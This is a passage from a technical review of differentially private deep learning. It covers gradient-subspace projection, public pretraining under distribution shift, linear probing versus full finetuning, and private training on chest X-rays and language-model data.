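All these methods assume that training makes progress in the directions that hold most of the gradient's length. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) tested a closely related assumption in training without privacy. They used the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The top k directions, where k is the number of classes, soon held nearly all of the gradient's length. But when Song and colleagues projected every update onto these directions, recomputing them at each step, the training loss stopped falling. Training went as well as with the full gradient when they instead removed these directions and kept only the small remainder.

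They found that training stalled in small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, and with several optimisers. Stalling also occurred before the end of training, since the convolutional network had reached only about 53 percent training accuracy at the switch.

They explain this by comparing the loss to a narrow valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. In their example, the loss is ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so more than 99 percent of its length lies along x. Yet the x part contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while the y part contributes 0.125. Moving only along x returns the parameters to the valley floor but can't reduce the loss any further. Random batches keep pushing the parameters up the walls, which makes the gradient point mostly across the valley. When Song and colleagues used gradients over the whole dataset and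 took small steps, the gradient no longer aligned with the steep directions.

This weakens the case for Projected DP-SGD, because directions that account for much of the gradient's length don't necessarily account for much of its usefulness. It also casts doubt on the assumption that the outside part of the gradient stays small relative to the inside part, which may hold in ordinary training but fail when updates can reduce only the inside part. Song and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise after each step increased the alignment, so the few dominant directions that Zhou and colleagues observed under DP-SGD may be partly caused by the privacy noise.

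The experiment does not refute the method, however. Zhou and colleagues use the second moments of gradients, not the Hessian, although they cite studies of the Hessian as part of their motivation. They also keep 50 or 70 directions, where Song and colleagues kept 10 for ten classes. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on MNIST, training was slower with k = 10 than with larger k, which suggests that this difference matters. Song and colleagues also compared projected training with noiseless updates. A projection that discards much of the useful gradient can still beat DP-SGD if the noise it removes would have done more harm, and Zhou and colleagues' method did beat DP-SGD at small ε.

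Later work supports the criticism, but also the idea that training in few dimensions can work. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations*, from ICML 2026, argues that the top Hessian directions explain how sharply the loss curves during training, but not how it falls. Song and colleagues, however, point to earlier work that trained a small network on CIFAR-10 within 15 dimensions without losing test accuracy. The 15 directions came from the path the parameters had taken in training, which in the valley example runs mostly along the floor. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) derives directions from how the final parameters depend on the initial ones. Restricting training to about 750 or 1,000 of these directions did little harm to the test loss.

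Such directions are harder to obtain privately because finding them requires a training run, and a run on private data leaks information unless it is private too. According to *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* (2026), Zheng and colleagues (2026) use information from training paths to choose the subspace for private training.

### Doing without public data

*Balancing Utility and Privacy* (2025) argues that a public dataset may be unavailable where privacy matters most. For example, a hospital with a rare type of scan may have no public scans to use. Zhou and colleagues considered estimating the subspace from the private gradients with differential privacy, but the error of the methods they knew grew as √p, which would bring back the dependence on p that they wanted to remove.

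This obstacle is partly fundamental. Dwork and colleagues proved in 2014 that the number of examples needed to estimate a subspace privately must, in general, grow with the dimension. *On Differentially Private Subspace Estimation in a Distribution-Free Setting* (2024) shows that the number can be independent of the dimension for easier datasets, whose singular values drop steeply enough after the k-th. Singular values measure how much of the data lies along each direction, and the ratio between successive values measures how steep the drop is. The paper also shows which kinds of drop are necessary and which are sufficient. The remaining question for private training is whether gradients have such a drop at a useful k, and whether it lasts long enough to justify the privacy budget used to find it.

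Another option is to update only some of the parameters, so that the others receive no noise. Bao and Bindschaedler describe picking them at random at each step. *When Do Fewer Coordinates Suffice in DP-SGD?* (2026) proposes TP-TopK, which trains on fewer coordinates from scratch and without public data. Individual coordinates take far less memory to store than directions that each involve every parameter, but a gradient concentrated in a few directions can still be spread over many coordinates.

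## Public pretrained features for private tasks that look different

Public data can also help before private training starts by giving the network useful features. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) give an example in *Position* using ImageNet, a set of web photographs in 1,000 classes. Private training from scratch reached about 39 percent accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, while a network pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8 percent at ε = 1.

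They doubt that public pretraining would help as much with sensitive data, because most tests of it use private tasks that resemble the public data. Many researchers pretrain on ImageNet and treat CIFAR-10 as private, yet every CIFAR-10 class has an identical ImageNet label, so the pretrained network has little left to learn. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match web images with their captions, can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. It classifies 96.2 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly without training on any of them, so ε = 0 for this zero-shot result. A similar model got only 59.6 percent on a medical task with two classes, where random guessing gets 50 percent.

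They mainly object that data scraped from the web may be sensitive too, and that private finetuning doesn't protect it. They also warn that the best pretrained models are too large to run on users' own devices, so people may have to send private data to a cloud service.

### Three tasks that CLIP handles badly

Thaker and colleagues replied in the 2024 version of their paper with tests under distribution shift, where the private data differ from the pretraining data. They used a version of CLIP pretrained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. CLIP's image network, here ViT-B/32, has about 88 million parameters and turns each image into 512 numbers, called features. They tested these features on three datasets. PCam contains microscope images of lymph nodes, and the task is to detect tumours. The other two contain satellite images, with 62 classes in fMoW and 45 in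 RESISC45.

For each task they compared training from scratch, full finetuning of all parameters, and linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on the fixed network's features. Without privacy, the accuracies were as follows:

| Task | Zero-shot | From scratch | Linear probing | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCam | 51.2% | 78.2% | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| fMoW | 1.64% | 19.7% | 42.1% | 58.2% |
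| RESISC45 | 56.3% | 41.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |

Thaker and colleagues then repeated the training at six values of ε from 0.3 to 5. Both ways of using the pretrained network beat training from scratch on all three tasks. At small ε, training from scratch reached about 10 percent accuracy on the satellite tasks. The pretrained features raised accuracy by up to 67 percentage points, apparently on RESISC45, but by at most about 4 points on PCam. On fMoW, private linear probing came close to the accuracy of non-private linear probing, but no private result in their plot exceeds 40 percent, far below the 58.2 percent of non-private finetuning.

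Linear probing was more accurate than full finetuning on every task, and by more than 50 points on RESISC45. Private full finetuning on that dataset was therefore less accurate than CLIP without any private data.

The 67-point gain probably overstates the value of public features. Training from scratch was weak even without privacy, and these runs lasted at most ten epochs. All runs used batches of 32, which is very small for private training. At that size, with c = 1 and σ = 1, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about 293 for the whole network, compared with about 5 for the RESISC45 classifier's roughly 23,000 parameters. Larger batches would probably have helped training from scratch and full finetuning most.

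PCam is the best test of the objection because it is medical and CLIP does no better than chance on it, but it also showed the smallest gain. The satellite images are not sensitive, and RESISC45 is only partly new to CLIP, which classifies 56.3 percent of its images correctly, compared with 2.2 percent for guessing. Thaker and colleagues note that images taken from above make up only 0.03 percent of LAION-2B, but that is still about 600,000 images. The quality of the public features also mattered, as linear probing was less accurate with features from a smaller set of 14 million images, though still more accurate than training from scratch.

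### Learning k numbers instead of d

To explain these results, Thaker and colleagues analyse a simpler problem, linear regression. An input x consists of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the output is

y = xᵀBα + noise.

All tasks share B, an unknown d × k matrix whose columns span a k-dimensional subspace, so they all depend on the same k combinations of the inputs. Each task can weight these combinations differently through its own vector α, which has k entries. B corresponds to the pretrained network, and α to the classifier that linear probing trains.

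Public data alone cannot solve the private task, because the private α can be anything. Suppose k = 1, and α is 1 in every public task but −1 in the private one. The public solution then predicts the wrong sign every time. But the public data still reveal B, so only one number has to be learned privately instead of d.

The method has two stages. It estimates the subspace from public examples of many tasks, then projects the private inputs onto it and estimates α with a variant of DP-SGD. With n private examples, Thaker and colleagues prove that

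excess error ≤ A · (k/n + k²/(n²ε²)) + γ²,

where γ is the sine of the largest angle between the estimated and true subspaces, and A covers logarithmic factors and the size of α. The term k/n is the usual cost of estimating k numbers, and k²/(n²ε²) is the cost of privacy. The proof treats the part of x outside the estimated subspace as extra noise. This works because the inputs are Gaussian, which makes that part independent of the rest.

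The error of private regression on all d inputs has the same form, with d in place of k and no γ². Reducing d to k therefore divides the ordinary error by d/k and the privacy error by (d/k)². Public features should thus help most when privacy is strong and private data are scarce.

The method's error is γ² plus a part that shrinks with more private examples. Reducing that second part to a value err requires about k/err + k/(ε√err) private examples, ignoring constants. For err = 0.01, ε = 1 and k = 5, this is 500 + 50 = 550. Working in all d = 25 dimensions would require 2,500 + 250 = 2,750. The saving requires about dk²/γ² public examples, which is 62,500 for γ = 0.1. The total error is then 0.02, because γ² adds 0.01.

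Thaker and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound on the error of private methods that take a fixed subspace estimate from public data and search only within it. If such a method had a lower error than the bound allows, an attacker could use its output to detect which examples it had trained on. The bound does not cover methods that use private data to correct the subspace or that ignore the public data. With γ = 0.1, the worst-case error of the two-stage method stays above about 0.01 no matter how many private examples there are. By the same formulas, private regression in all 25 dimensions is more accurate than the two-stage method once there are about 2,000 private examples.

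In a simulation with 100 public tasks, d = 25, k = 5 and ε = 1.1, ordinary DP-SGD had a high error. Estimating the subspace from 500 public examples reduced the error, and using 2,000 examples brought it close to the error with the true subspace. With 500 examples, each task has only five, too few to solve for 25 unknowns, so the benefit came from pooling tasks. Further improvements to the subspace estimate helped less because privacy noise became the main source of error. The simulated data follow the theory's assumptions exactly, so the results support the analysis but don't show that real features behave the same way.

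For real features, Thaker and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They computed the covariance matrix of CLIP's features on each private dataset and found that a few directions hold most of the variation. This is a property of the images, whereas the theory requires the solutions of different tasks to lie in a common subspace and even assumes that inputs vary equally in all directions. The success of linear probing is better evidence, since a classifier on fixed features would fail if those features lacked the relevant information. On fMoW, however, non-private linear probing trails full finetuning by 16 points, so the fixed features lack some of the relevant information there.

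### When the tasks share no structure

Two of Wu's co-authors have since shown that public data can help much less without a shared subspace. *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift* (Setlur, Thaker and Ullman, 2026) studies regression in which the public and private parameters differ by a random vector that can point in any of d directions. If the difference is small relative to the desired accuracy, either the public or the private dataset must be large enough to solve the task almost on its own. If the difference is large, public data do not help. For d = 25, an error of 0.01 and ε = 1, learning requires at least about 2,500 public examples or 2,750 examples in total even without any shift, again ignoring constants. The two-stage method needs only 550 private examples because the shared subspace leaves only 5 of the 25 directions to learn.

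Other theories limit the size of the shift instead. *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (2024) gives algorithms that are always private, and are accurate if the distributions of public and private inputs are not too different. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) rotates the data by an angle between pretraining and private finetuning, and finds that the test loss rises with the angle. Both results are compatible with the theory of Thaker and colleagues, where rotating the subspace is harmful even though a large change in α is harmless.

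### Training the last layer or the whole network

Without privacy, linear probing usually performs worse than finetuning. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), it had the lowest AUC of the methods compared, 59.5 percent. *On the Convergence of Differentially-Private Fine-tuning* (Ke, Hou and colleagues, 2024) explains why privacy can reverse this order. For a two-layer linear network, it bounds the final loss of linear probing by the best loss possible with the fixed features, plus a noise term that grows with the size of the last layer. Full finetuning can improve the features, but its noise term also grows with the dimension of the input. Linear probing therefore has the better bound when the features are good or the noise is large. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that one method is better.

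Their experiments fit this pattern. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy changed with the noise level σ as follows:

| σ | Linear probing | Half probing, then half finetuning | Full finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no privacy) | 82.4% | 95.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 69.6% | 69.9% |
| 0.3 | 61.1% | 66.1% | 53.3% |
| 1.0 | 60.4% | 59.8% | 30.9% |

Starting with linear probing helps because finetuning then begins with a useful classifier instead of a random one. In the table, linear probing lost 21 points between σ = 0 and σ = 0.1 but only one more when the noise grew tenfold, which suggests that noise was not the only cause. Clipping probably caused much of the first drop, either through bias or by making the steps too small for ten epochs of training to be enough.

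These tests have the overlap between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that Tramèr and colleagues criticise. *Escaping Iterative Parameter-Space Noise* still uses this pair of datasets, with a smaller version of ImageNet, to test distribution shift.

### Chest X-rays and text in 2026

Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger medical test in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*. They trained all of a network's parameters on five chest X-ray datasets from four countries, starting from random parameters or from one of four pretrained networks. The table gives the average AUC for detecting five findings.

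| Pretraining | AUC at ε ≤ 1 | AUC without privacy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 63.9% |
| ImageNet | 66.8% | 84.6% |
| DINOv3 (1.7 billion web images, no labels) | 73.2% | 85.7% |
| Chest X-rays from another source | 82.1% | 87.1% |
| The same chest X-rays, with differential privacy | 77.2% | 84.4% |

Pretraining on everyday photographs helped a great deal here, which supports Thaker and colleagues on a clearly sensitive task. But distribution shift reduced performance much more under privacy. The advantage of pretraining on chest X-rays over ImageNet, calculated before rounding, was 2.6 points without privacy and 15.3 points at ε ≤ 1. On the smallest dataset, with 12,000 training images, it grew from 5.8 to 31.1 points. A hospital that tested pretrained networks without privacy could easily underestimate how much the choice matters for private training.

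Part of this advantage has the same cause as the high scores on CIFAR-10. The networks pretrained on chest X-rays had already learned to detect the same five findings, so they were working classifiers before private training began. In seven of their 40 private runs, the model was best after the first epoch. The advantage also depended on the hospital. When Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth, pretraining on chest X-rays did best in four of the five tests at ε ≤ 1. The exception was a dataset mostly from intensive care, on which pretraining on ImageNet did slightly better.

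They also compared ways of finetuning on two of the datasets. Linear probing, which trains only the last layer, beat full finetuning in 10 of 12 comparisons, by 2.1 points on average over all 12. LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices inside the network and trains them together with the last layer, beat full finetuning in 11 of the 12, with an average gain of 4.3 points over all 12. For the network pretrained on ImageNet, LoRA's average gain was 10 points. Linear probing's advantage under privacy seems to come from training few parameters, and also training a few well-placed ones inside the network can do better than training the last layer alone.

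In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how well an attacker can tell whether a text was in a language model's private finetuning data. At ε = 8, the attacker's average AUC was 0.78 for texts similar to the pretraining data and 0.73 for unfamiliar ones, such as German Wikipedia articles, so unfamiliar data may be slightly harder to attack under the same guarantee. Training only the last layer did not make the data safer. On a set of chat dialogues, the AUC was 0.98 with last-layer training and 0.69 with LoRA.

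At ε = 0.1, differential privacy limits the AUC to about 0.55 if the finetuning and comparison texts come from the same source, but the measured averages were 0.64 and 0.61. Something other than memorisation probably affected the scores, and it may also have affected the ranking of the methods.

### Scraped data and cloud services

Linear probing partly addresses the worry about cloud services. A network with 88 million parameters takes up about 0.35 gigabytes, so a hospital can run it on its own computers, store 512 numbers per image and train the classifier on those. Thaker and colleagues make this point about memory and computation. Linear probing does not help when only a far larger model has good enough features, because every image must still pass through the whole network.

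Their results do not show whether scraped data are safe to treat as public. Tramèr and colleagues describe a company that privately finetunes GPT-2 on its users' messages. The model can still reveal the phone number of a real person, Peter W., who posted it online with some technical documents years earlier. The company could truthfully claim ε = 0.1, since the guarantee covers only the messages. LAION-2B itself illustrates the problem. It is part of LAION-5B, which its creators withdrew because it indexed child sexual abuse material.

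*Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* also criticizes private finetuning for leaving much of the training data unprotected. One remedy is to make pretraining private as well. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues did this for their chest X-rays, with ε = 7.93 for each image. AUC was about 5 points lower than with unprotected pretraining on the same images, but at ε ≤ 1 it was still 4 points higher than with DINOv3. The formal guarantee is weak, though, since an ε of 7.93 allows one image to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 2,800.
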